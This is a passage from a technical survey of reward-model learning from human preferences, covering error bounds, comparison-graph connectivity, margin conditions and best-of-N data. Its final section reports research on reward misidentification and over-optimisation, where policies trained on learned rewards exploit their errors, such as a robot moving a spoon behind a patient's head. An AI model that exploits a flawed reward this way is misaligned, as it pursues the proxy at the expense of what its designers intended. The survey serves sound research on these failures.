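The lemma has a short proof based on the square root of a wrong candidate's likelihood ratio against the correct model. For a single random comparison, this root has expected value 1 − h²/2, where h² is the average squared Hellinger distance between the two models' label distributions. (The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.) For n independent comparisons, the expected value is at most e^(−nh²/2). By Markov's inequality and a union bound,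 with probability at least 1 − δ no candidate has a root above (N/δ)e^(−nh²/2). The maximum likelihood model has a likelihood ratio of at least 1, so its h² is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. The squared difference in preference probability never exceeds the squared Hellinger distance, which proves the lemma with a constant of 2 instead of 4.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 50,000 comparisons, the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error in the preference probability by 3.7 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error in probability is at least γ times the error in the reward difference, so dividing this bound by γ bounds the root-mean-square error of Δ̂. That error is at most 0.35 for B = 2. For B = 5 the bound is 5.5, which is vacuous because a constant reward has a smaller error.

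This conversion loses information. On near-certain pairs σ is nearly flat, which makes Δ* hard to estimate from a probability, but the labels on those pairs are also much less noisy than coin flips. The Hellinger distance accounts for both effects. Converting it directly, without going through squared probabilities, introduces about one factor of 1/γ instead of two and lowers the bounds to 0.18 for B = 2 and 0.94 for B = 5. A small part of the improvement comes from the better constant.

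### Linear rewards

For a linear reward with d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where ŵ and w* are the fitted and label-generating weights, and C is a constant that they leave unspecified. They also allow a regularisation term, which a developer can set to zero if the comparisons cover every feature direction. The matrix Σ is the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the dataset, with vᵢ the feature difference of the i-th pair, and the norm is

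‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ = √((1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ·(ŵ − w*))²).

This is the root-mean-square error in Δ̂ over the compared pairs, so the theorem is about reward differences even though it is written in terms of weights.

The lemma by Zhu and colleagues computes γ from the largest possible reward. In the running example, this reward is 1, which gives γ = 0.197. But reward differences can be twice as large as rewards, so the correct value is 0.105. They use the correct formula in a later theorem.

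The proof bounds how far label noise can move the fitted weights ŵ from w*. The noise gives the loss a non-zero gradient at w*, and the curvature of the loss limits how far ŵ moves as a result. The curvature is at least γ, so the root-mean-square error is at most 1/γ times the size of the gradient, measured relative to Σ. Each label has a variance of at most 1/4, and the noise acts in d directions, so the squared size of the gradient is at most d/(4n) on average. The mean squared error is therefore at most about d/(4γ²n). For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, a standard tail inequality replaces d with d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ).

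The error depends less strongly on γ in large samples. Zhu and colleagues show that the maximum likelihood estimate is asymptotically normal, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by n. The information from one comparison is σ′(Δ*)vvᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of σ. (The matrix they display sums over ordered pairs, so it counts a comparison of two responses twice.) Since the slope is at least γ, the mean squared error over the compared pairs is at most d/(γn). The variance of a label also equals σ′(Δ*), so it falls with the slope and cancels one of the two factors of 1/γ in the finite-sample bound. That bound lacks this cancellation because its proof treats every label as if it were as noisy as a coin flip.

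The table gives the root-mean-square error in Δ̂ for 50,000 comparisons and B = 2.

| Features d | Lemma with C = 1, ignoring δ | Bound with the constant derived above, 95% confidence | Large-sample formula, √(d/(γn)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 2.73 | 1.40 | 0.88 |

With 100 features, all three figures are small enough to be useful. With 4,096, the lemma is vacuous if C = 1, and the large-sample formula is again unreliable. The norm-based Rademacher bound is 0.92 for any number of features, so it is tighter than the 95% bound at d = 4,096 but looser at d = 100.

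The gap between the two rates widens quickly with B. If B = 5 and every pair has a difference near that limit, the finite-sample argument gives an average error of up to 3.4 for d = 100, while the large-sample formula gives 0.55. A developer who used the 1/γ² rate to choose a sample size would plan for about 38 times as many comparisons as the large-sample theory requires.

### Lower bounds

No fitting method could improve much on these rates. A minimax lower bound makes this precise by giving an error that every method must incur on at least one problem in a class. Zhu and colleagues say their bound can be shown to be optimal by an argument like the one Shah and colleagues used for fixed lists of items.

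In the running example with d = 100, suppose each comparison isolates one feature and each feature appears in 500 comparisons. Each feature's reward difference is either +0.106 or −0.106, with equal probability, so the first response wins 52.6% or 47.4% of the time. Even the best rule, a majority vote over the 500 labels, picks the wrong sign about 12% of the time. Any estimate with the wrong sign is off by at least 0.106. For any method, the mean squared error is therefore at least 0.12 × 0.106², or a root-mean-square error of 0.036. Maximum likelihood achieves about 0.089 on this problem, so no other method can reduce the error by more than a factor of 2.5.

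The calculation gives the same √(d/n) rate for other values of d and n, as long as the norm of the weights stays within its cap. The cap matters with 4,096 features, because the hardest problem of this form would need a weight vector of norm 22 and the running example allows a norm of at most 1. When there are many features, knowing that the norm is small therefore greatly reduces the data needed. The calculation does not justify the factor of 1/γ², and results for large samples show that this factor is unnecessary.

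### Coverage of the compared pairs

Every bound so far limits the error averaged over the pairs that labellers compared. This average can be small even if the model estimates the rewards of some responses very poorly.

Suppose a prompt has a reference response and two alternatives, all three about equally good. Labellers compare the first alternative with the reference 10 times and the second 1,000 times. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so the reward difference estimated from m comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√m, which is 0.63 for the first alternative and 0.063 for the second. If the estimate for the first is zero, its 95% interval is roughly ±1.24, which corresponds to preference probabilities from 22% to 78%.

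The first alternative has a weight of only 1% in the average over all 1,010 comparisons, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.089. If the developer later uses the reward model equally often on both alternatives, the error is 0.45. Another 1,000 comparisons of the second alternative would reduce the average error over the dataset but would not make the estimate for the first alternative any less uncertain.

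For a linear reward, coverage depends on directions in feature space. The large-sample standard error of Δ̂ for a pair with feature difference u is at most

√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u / (γn)).

The quantity uᵀΣ⁻¹u is large when few compared pairs differ in the direction of u. A response that never appeared in the data can therefore be well covered, provided other pairs differ in the same features. Zhu and colleagues point out that this suggests collecting data by next comparing the pair with the largest uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

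### The comparison graph

For a fixed list of items, each with its own reward, the comparisons form a graph whose nodes are the items and whose edges join items that labellers have compared. Zhu and colleagues note that Σ is then the Laplacian matrix of this graph, the case that Shah and colleagues analysed. If the graph has two disconnected parts, adding a constant to every reward in one part doesn't change any label probability, so no number of comparisons within the parts can determine how rewards in one compare with rewards in the other.

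A connected graph can still be a poor design if it is nearly disconnected, in which case the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, called the Fiedler value, is close to zero. When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the variance of an estimated difference between two of them is about four times the electrical resistance between them in a network where each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1.

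| Design | Comparisons per edge | Fiedler value | Root-mean-square standard error, all pairs | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each response against the next | 100 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Star, one response against all others | 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Every pair | 18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the chain, the estimated reward difference between the first and last responses is the sum of ten separately estimated differences, so their errors accumulate. Comparing every pair of responses gives only 18 labels per pair, but many labels from other pairs also help estimate each difference indirectly.

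A bound that divides by the Fiedler value must hold for the worst possible pattern of rewards, so it overstates how much a bad design typically increases the error. The chain's Fiedler value is 1/25 of the complete graph's, but its average squared error is only 4 times as large.

Preference data for language models rarely form one connected graph, because labellers compare responses only within a prompt. The missing connections between prompts are harmless if the reward model is never used to compare scores across prompts. But a model that learned a separate reward for every response would be useless on new prompts. Shared features let comparisons on one prompt inform reward estimates on another, so a measure of coverage has to take them into account.

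### Connectivity for general reward classes

Pukdee and colleagues extend the Fiedler value to any class of rewards and any test distribution. For two rewards f and g in the class, let V(f − g) be the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The connectivity is

λ = inf over f, g of E_compared[(Δf − Δg)²] / V(f − g),

where Δf and Δg are the reward differences under f and g. It is near zero if two rewards in the class nearly agree on the compared pairs but disagree on the test responses. For a fixed list of items with a uniform test distribution, λ is the Fiedler value multiplied by the number of items. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

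Two independent test responses to a prompt have an expected squared difference of 2V. Combining this with the conversion from excess risk gives

E_test[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] ≤ (2/λ) · E_compared[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] ≤ (4/(γλ)) · excess risk.

If the compared pairs follow the same distribution as the test pairs, λ is 2 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For d = 100 and the large-sample excess risk of 0.001 nats, the upper bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.14 when λ = 2 and 1.4 when λ = 0.02.

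Pukdee and colleagues' main estimation theorem inserts a Rademacher bound for the excess risk. Up to constants that depend on the range of the rewards, the mean squared error on test pairs is at most

(1/λ) · [ Rad(reward differences) + √(log(2/δ)/n) ],

with probability at least 1 − δ. For linear rewards, the bracket shrinks as 1/√n, so the root-mean-square error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The theorem is more general than the linear bound and pays for this with a slower rate.

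It assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the class contains r*, and that the winner and loser are independent draws given the prompt, with the winner's distribution proportional to e^(r*) times the loser's. Ordinary preference data do not satisfy the last condition. If a developer samples two responses from one model and asks a labeller to choose, whether a response wins depends on the response it is compared with. The chain of inequalities above does not need this condition, because it uses only the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

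Pukdee and colleagues ran simulations with a two-layer network and 16 possible responses, with rewards between −1 and 1. Between 512 and 32,768 comparisons, the root-mean-square error in the reward fell by a factor of 2.4, as did the error in preference probabilities. This is close to the n^(−1/4) rate, although the error showed no clear change when they then quadrupled the data. They also distorted the label probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but r* remained the best Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the reward error was 0.073. The fitted preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for undistorted labels, because of the model's form rather than a shortage of data.

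### Easy and hard negatives

Pukdee and colleagues used the same simulations to test whether the choice of losing responses affects what a reward model learns. They drew the loser with probability proportional to e^(αr*), for α from −16 to 16. A negative α gives "easy negatives", which have low rewards, and a positive α gives "hard negatives", which have high rewards. For each α, they computed the connectivity and the share of pairs that the fitted model ordered correctly under a uniform test distribution.

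Connectivity was low at both extremes. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. One would expect this asymmetry from a worst-case measure, since the rewards that are hard to tell apart may not include r*.

The terms can mislead because α changes the winner as well as the loser in this design. A response's probability of being the winner is proportional to e^((α+1)r*), so the winner and loser both come mostly from the bottom of the list when α = −16 and from the top when α = 16. In practice, "easy negatives" usually means clearly bad responses paired with good ones, which the experiment did not test. It does show that concentrating comparisons on a few responses, good or bad, leaves the rest poorly estimated.

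In another experiment, Pukdee and colleagues chose the distribution of losers to maximise connectivity and scaled r* up or down. The optimised distribution always raised connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when the reward differences were large. When they were small, the labels were nearly random.

They also tested their linear rewards for the four public datasets on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions. Another reward model labeled these pairs.

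| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, which emphasise safety, also have the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger reward margins. A simpler explanation is that UltraFeedback's training and test pairs come from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but about the same accuracy, so connectivity does not predict small differences in accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them.

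### A bound on the parameters of a neural network

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim to bound the error of a neural reward model without any limit on the complexity of its class. They bound the error in the network's parameters. The gradient of a reward difference with respect to the parameters replaces the feature difference, and Σ becomes the average outer product of these gradients.

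For linear rewards without regularisation, their bound on ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ is

(1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n ).

This bound depends on d, n and γ in the same way as Zhu and colleagues' bound, but has an explicit constant. Chen and colleagues call it tighter because the earlier bound includes a regularisation term that does not shrink with n. That comparison holds the strength of regularisation fixed, but Zhu and colleagues already note that this strength can be zero when Σ is invertible (as Chen and colleagues assume) or can shrink in proportion to 1/n. For linear rewards, the new theorem therefore improves at most the constants.

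The improvement for non-linear rewards is more substantial. Zhu and colleagues' bound for that case does not go to zero even with unlimited data, while the new one does. It requires several conditions:

- Some setting of the parameters reproduces r* exactly.
- The reward and its first two derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded, and the second derivatives change smoothly.
- The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is positive.
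- The number of comparisons exceeds a threshold, and the norm of the parameters is below a limit that depends on the other constants.

The eigenvalue condition makes the size of the network matter again. Σ has one row per parameter, and its rank is at most the number of comparisons, n. So with 50,000 comparisons, the smallest eigenvalue is zero for any network with more than 50,000 parameters. Some networks fail the condition with any dataset. In a network with ReLU units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every reward unchanged, so no comparison can give information about that direction in parameter space.

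The limit on the norm is just as strict. If all the smoothness constants are 1 and the network has 84 parameters, the norm must be below 0.00003 for any dataset. A nearly linear network has much smaller constants, so its limit is looser. The theorem is best read as a result about small, nearly linear changes to a model. It replaces one measure of complexity with others, the parameter count and the smoothness constants.

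A second theorem evaluates Σ at the fitted parameters instead of the unknown correct ones, so a developer can compute its smallest eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues use this to choose comparisons that raise that eigenvalue. They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an 84-parameter reward model and 100 initial comparisons. Accuracy was 73% at first. Adding 50 random comparisons raised it to 77%, while adding 50 chosen by their method raised it to 96%. The correlation between the learned and actual rewards was 0.68 with the random additions and 0.99 with the chosen ones. These gains are striking for so few labels, but they come from one small task, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs.

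### Tree-shaped data

A developer can also change the structure of the dataset before anyone labels it. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing responses. In a chain-based dataset, the language model writes every response independently. In a tree-based dataset, it writes a shared opening, then several continuations, each of which branches again. Every path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, so many of the compared responses share a prefix.

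The theory treats reward learning as inference on a graph whose nodes are possible responses. Some edges represent comparisons, and others represent similarities the pretrained model has already learned. The uncertainty about a reward difference is the variance that accumulates along a path between the two responses, much as in the chain of 11 responses above. The function F(M) describes the variety of the task. It is the smallest average within-group uncertainty achievable by dividing all responses into M groups of roughly equal size.

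If F(M) falls as M^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty along the similarity edges stays above a fixed level, the tree-based design has lower uncertainty by a factor of order

(log n)^(1−a) / log log n.

If the uncertainty along the similarity edges instead approaches zero, the chain-based design is better by a factor of order (log n)^(2a/(2+a)). For tasks with less variety, the two designs are equivalent up to a constant.

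These factors are small at realistic sample sizes. With n = 50,000 and a = 0.5, and ignoring unknown constants, the tree reduces the variance by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and increases it by a factor of 2.6 in the second. Which case applies depends on how well the pretrained model relates similar responses, which a developer would have to measure. Qiu and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

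The theory also makes the strong assumption that each comparison provides a numerical difference in reward with logistic noise, whereas a real labeller usually only picks a winner. Another strong assumption is that the trained reward model behaves like an optimal Bayesian reasoner on the graph, which no theorem establishes for a neural network trained by gradient descent. The result is therefore a model of generalisation and does not guarantee the accuracy of any particular fitted reward.

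Qiu and colleagues tested the two designs on conversation, mathematics and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 pairs per design for each task. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and also judged the final language models. Models trained against the tree-based reward won 74%, 63% and 58% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained against the chain-based one. These win rates measure the policies, not the error in Δ̂. Labelling also differed between the designs. For tree-based pairs, GPT-4 received the shared prefix as context and compared only the remainders, which may have made its labels less noisy. The experiment therefore supports collecting tree-based data, but it does not show that the graph structure causes the improvement.

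## Ranking responses correctly

A reward model picks the better of two responses whenever its estimated reward difference Δ̂ has the same sign as the true difference Δ*, even if the size of Δ̂ is wrong. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs on which the signs agree. Accuracy on noisy labels, by contrast, stays below 100% even for a model that orders every pair correctly.

### From estimation error to order

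The estimated difference Δ̂ ranks a pair correctly if its error is less than the margin |Δ*|. If Δ* is 0.8, for example, any estimate less than 0.8 away from it is positive. Pukdee and colleagues state this condition with "at most" instead of "less than", which would also allow Δ̂ = 0, a tie. The proof of their accuracy theorem uses "less than", so the theorem is unaffected.

For any threshold k > 0, the model orders a pair correctly if the margin is at least k and the error is less than k. Therefore

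accuracy ≥ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − P(|Δ̂ − Δ*| ≥ k) ≥ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − E[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²]/k².

The second step applies Markov's inequality to the squared error. Suppose 80% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.3. With k = 1, the model orders at least 0.80 − 0.09 = 71% of pairs correctly.

Accuracy can be this low. The model could be off by exactly 1 on 9% of the pairs, all with a margin of 1, and so give both responses in each pair the same score. The narrow margins on 20% of the pairs could be so close to zero that tiny errors reverse them all. Typical errors reverse far fewer pairs. If the errors were Gaussian and unrelated to the margin, they would reverse fewer than one in 2,000 of the pairs with wide margins and at most half of the others, so accuracy would be about 90% or higher.

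The best k depends on the distribution of margins. In the running example with d = 100, the large-sample root-mean-square error is 0.14. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best threshold is 0.43, which guarantees an accuracy of 68%. Gaussian errors of the same size would give 97%.

### The accuracy theorem and its tests

Theorem 6.8 of Pukdee and colleagues inserts their estimation bound into this inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

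accuracy ≥ sup over k > 0 of [ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − D · C(n, δ)/(k²λ) ],

where D is a constant, λ is the connectivity, and C(n, δ) is the Rademacher complexity of the reward differences plus a confidence term, divided by the curvature constant. The theorem has the same premises as the estimation bound, including that the class contains r*. For linear rewards C(n, δ) shrinks as 1/√n, so halving k without weakening the second term takes 16 times as many comparisons.

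With the constants in the proof, the bound on the mean squared error in the running example is about 22/λ. The bound is 11 even when the compared pairs have the same distribution as the test pairs (λ = 2), while a constant reward has a squared error of at most 4. Reducing the second term to 10 percentage points at k = 1 would take about 600 million comparisons. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what accuracy depends on, but not for choosing a sample size.

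To test the role of margins, Pukdee and colleagues compared two rewards that rank 16 responses identically. The first was the output of a small random network. The second replaced each score with its rank, evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so that any two scores differed by at least 0.125. Networks trained on labels from the second reward ordered more pairs correctly, though the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. The advantage was largest on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest original margins. This supports the theorem, but even spacing can also widen the average margin, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the smallest margins.

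Linear rewards trained on four public datasets had different average margins when tested on UltraFeedback pairs. The averages were 11.3 for the reward trained on UltraFeedback, 10.8 for HH-RLHF, 10.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 8.8 for SHP. The SHP reward had the smallest average margin but was more accurate than the rewards trained on the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so margins alone do not explain the differences in accuracy.

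The gap of 8 percentage points in accuracy between the best and worst datasets is too large to come from random variation between training runs, since the standard errors over five runs were at most 0.55 points. But four datasets are too few to show how much of the gap comes from margins.

The margins in this experiment are also the fitted |Δ̂|, not the true |Δ*|. A difference of 10 corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%, yet the fitted rewards misordered 18% to 26% of the test pairs. Such large values may reflect overfitting more than the clarity of the preferences.

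The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which removes random label noise from the measurement. The theorem assumes that a single r* generates the training labels and defines the correct order, but here some of the errors may be disagreements between Skywork and the people or models that labelled the training data. Both Skywork and the frozen embeddings also derive from Llama-3.1-8B, which may make Skywork's ordering easier to reproduce than a human one.

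### Easy to order, hard to measure

Wide margins make responses easier to rank but make reward differences harder to estimate, because nearly unanimous labels carry little information about the size of the difference. The table shows both effects for repeated labels on a single pair. The second column gives the number of labels at which the majority is correct with 95% probability.

| Reward difference Δ* | Labels needed for the order | Labels needed for the size (standard error 0.1) |
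|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 1 | 11 | 510 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1 | 15,000 |

A bound that goes through squared error therefore penalises wide margins for a difficulty that does not affect the order. One can avoid this by going directly from excess risk to order. If r* belongs to the class, the excess risk is the average KL divergence between the actual and fitted preference probabilities. A model that misorders a pair puts its probability on the wrong side of one half, so its divergence on that pair is at least kl(σ(|Δ*|)‖1/2), which grows with the margin. On pairs distributed like the training data, it follows that

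accuracy ≥ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − (excess risk)/kl(σ(k)‖1/2).

Suppose the excess risk is 0.01 nats and every pair has the same margin.

| Margin | Misordered pairs, bound through squared error | Misordered pairs, direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 10 | vacuous | 1.4% |

As margins widen, the curvature constant makes the first bound worse, while the direct bound improves. However, the Rademacher bounds on the excess risk in the direct argument still grow with the cap on the rewards, and connectivity does not transfer the direct result to a different test distribution, because it relates squared differences and not KL divergences.

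### Margin conditions

With margins spread evenly from zero, some pairs are always too close to order. A margin condition limits how common such pairs are. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* uses one for the task of choosing the best of a finite set of responses. For each prompt, let p be the probability that a labeller prefers the best response to a given alternative. The condition requires that, for some α between 0 and 1,

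P(p − 1/2 ≤ t) ≤ c · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2.

A larger α means that p is close to 1/2 less often. If p is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the condition holds with α = 1/2 and c = 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition implies one of the same form on the gap in r* between the best response and the runner-up.

The paper bounds the regret, which is the average loss in r* from choosing the response with the highest r̂ instead of the best one. Let m be the mean squared error of the rewards, summed over the responses to a prompt. Up to constants, the regret is at most m^(1/(3−2α)) with the margin condition, and m^(1/3) without it.

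The published proof assumes the largest possible regret on every prompt with a large error. Bounding the regret by the size of the error gives a better exponent. Let e be the sum of the absolute errors on a prompt. The regret on that prompt is at most e, and it is zero unless the gap between the best response and the runner-up is at most e. For any η > 0, prompts with e ≤ η contribute at most η · P(gap ≤ η) to the average regret. The others contribute at most E[e²]/η, because e < e²/η when e > η. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a regret of order m^(1/(2−α)).

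Without any margin condition, the new exponent is 1/2. The published theorem improves on this only if α > 1/2, so its comparison with m^(1/3) overstates the benefit of clear preferences. Clear preferences still help, since the exponent 1/(2−α) rises from 1/2 to 1 as α increases.

The condition is hard to apply to language models. A long response usually has variants that differ by a word or a comma, so the gap between the best response and the runner-up is almost always close to zero. The condition is better suited to a choice among a few distinct candidates. The paper describes it as verifiable from estimated winning probabilities, but it covers pairs where the preference is arbitrarily close to even. Distinguishing a 51% preference from an even one takes about 10,000 labels on the same pair, so the condition can be checked with data only down to some smallest t.

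### Rates for deep networks

The same paper bounds m for deep networks. It assumes that the comparisons connect all the responses and that r* is a smooth function of d inputs, where the smoothness β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. For a network of suitable size, m is then of order n^(−β/(d+2β)), up to logarithms and a constant that grows as a power of d. The regret is this quantity raised to the power 1/(3−2α). Both shrink more slowly with n when r* is less smooth or d is larger.

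For d = 10 and β = 2, the table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve the regret bound.

| Margin exponent α | Published bound | With exponent 1/(2−α) |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.1 million | 16,000 |
| 1/2 | 16,000 | 1,400 |
| near 1 | 128 | 128 |

Clear preferences improve these figures greatly, but the bound shrinks slowly even in the best case. With 4,096 inputs and β = 2, the factor n^(−β/(d+2β)) is still 0.995 after 50,000 comparisons. The bound therefore cannot explain why reward models learn from datasets of this size, unless r* depends on far fewer inputs. The rate is slow partly because the proof controls the error of all networks at once. The best possible exponent for estimating a function of this smoothness from noisy values is twice as large.

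The experiments used 16,384 training comparisons, ten inputs and two possible responses per prompt. As networks grew from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep, regret first fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. This matches the expected trade-off between a network's flexibility and its tendency to fit noise, but it does not support the theorem's specific network size, which for β = 2 would be about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep.

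A second experiment made between 10% and 80% of the training labels ambiguous by replacing their preference probabilities with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose and varied more between runs. On average, each replaced label is a coin flip, so replacing 80% of them is equivalent to flipping each label with probability 40%. The experiment confirms that label noise slows learning, but it does not test the margin condition, because the margins under r* stayed the same.

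### Best-of-N preference data

Developers can widen margins by choosing which responses to pair. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the winner. The loser is either the worst response or a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs.

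Their main results concern a simpler version in which the loser is a separate random response from the same model. The data then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and r* is the logarithm of a response's probability of being the winner divided by its probability of being the loser. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that the judge ranks no higher than y. If each individual response is rare, then

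Δ* ≈ (N − 1) · log(F(y₁)/F(y₂)).

| Percentiles of the two responses | Δ* for N = 2 | Δ* for N = 4 | Δ* for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 1.6 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.4 |

r* always ranks responses in the same order as the judge, but the size of Δ* depends only on N and the two percentiles. It is the same whether the judge considers the 90th-percentile response slightly or vastly better than the median one. A reward model trained on this data can therefore rank responses perfectly without containing information about how much better one is than another.

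When the loser comes from the same N responses, the judge prefers the winner in every pair. Increasing the fitted reward differences then always lowers the loss, so their size depends on the developer's cap on the rewards. With a cap and a randomly chosen loser, the best fit approaches that of the simpler version as N grows. If the loser is the worst of the N responses, the best fit instead approaches that of a version in which the loser is the worst of a separate set of N responses.

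Pukdee and colleagues argue that a larger N widens margins but reduces connectivity, because the winners all come from the top of the range. In the simpler version, where the loser is still a random response, connectivity can fall by at most about half. For any two rewards f and g in the class, the expected squared disagreement on a pair is at least the variance of f − g over the model's responses, whatever the winner is. For two random responses, it is twice that variance. Connectivity can fall much further if the loser is the worst of N, because nearly all pairs then compare the top of the range with the bottom.

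The curvature constant affects their accuracy bound more. The bound assumes that the class contains r*, so the cap on the rewards must rise with N. At N = 16, a reward difference of 24 makes the factor 1/γ about 26 billion. This again makes the size of reward differences hard to estimate, but need not make the order of the responses harder to learn.

In simulations with 16 responses, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 was as good or better, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity. Another possible cause is the networks' output range, which appears to have been limited to rewards between −1 and 1, while reward differences under r* reach 3.4 for N = 2 and 21 for N = 8. Networks with that limit could not represent r*, so some error would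 remain however much data they were given.

N = 2 never gave higher accuracy than larger values of N in experiments with UltraFeedback prompts, Skywork as the judge, and a linear reward on frozen features. A dataset of 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as one of 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the N = 2 dataset required half as many generated responses.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce. A tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, not about log₂ N as they suggest, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 pairwise judgements, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The recommendation makes sense only if a labeller can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as may be possible with images.

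A developer can also widen particular margins by changing which responses the model generates. Because Δ* depends on how many responses fall between the two in a pair, Pukdee and colleagues advise generating more responses in the range that matters for the task. The position of that range also matters because r* changes faster at low percentiles. Moving from the 1st to the 10th percentile changes r* 24 times as much as moving from the 90th to the 99th, although both steps span 9% of responses.

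They tested this advice with 512 pairs per dataset and N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy improved when they generated more low-scoring responses and fell when they generated more high-scoring ones, as they had predicted for safety. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, accuracy improved with fewer medium-scoring responses. They argue that the model's answers were already strong, so even its medium-scoring responses lay above the range that separates wrong answers from right ones. This is plausible, but it means a developer would need to know the scores of the test responses before deciding what to generate.

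## Optimising a policy against the learned reward

A reward model that orders almost every test pair correctly can still produce a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, about as many as in the running example. The comparisons came from three simulated robot tasks in which the researchers knew r*. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on r*.

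| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, trained on r̂ | Success rate, trained on r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning itself had worked. In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned the signed distance, so the policy moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the policy but raised test accuracy only slightly.

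Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and optimised policies against reward models trained on its labels. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

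The average error weights each response by how often it occurs in the data. Optimisation makes responses that r̂ overrates more frequent, so the average error on the new distribution can be much larger. Bounding this error also requires a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

Let h = r̂ − r* be the error on a single response, after removing any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Suppose the two responses in each compared pair are drawn independently from the reference policy. In the running example with d = 100, the large-sample root-mean-square error in Δ̂ is 0.14. A reward difference contains two independent errors, so the root-mean-square of h is 0.14/√2, or about 0.1.

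### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest r̂. The squared error of the selected response is at most the sum of the squared errors of all N responses. Taking expectations gives

E[h² of the selected response] ≤ N · E[h² under the reference policy].

The root-mean-square error therefore grows by a factor of at most √N. At N = 100, an error of 0.1 can grow to as much as 1.0, half the range of rewards in the running example.

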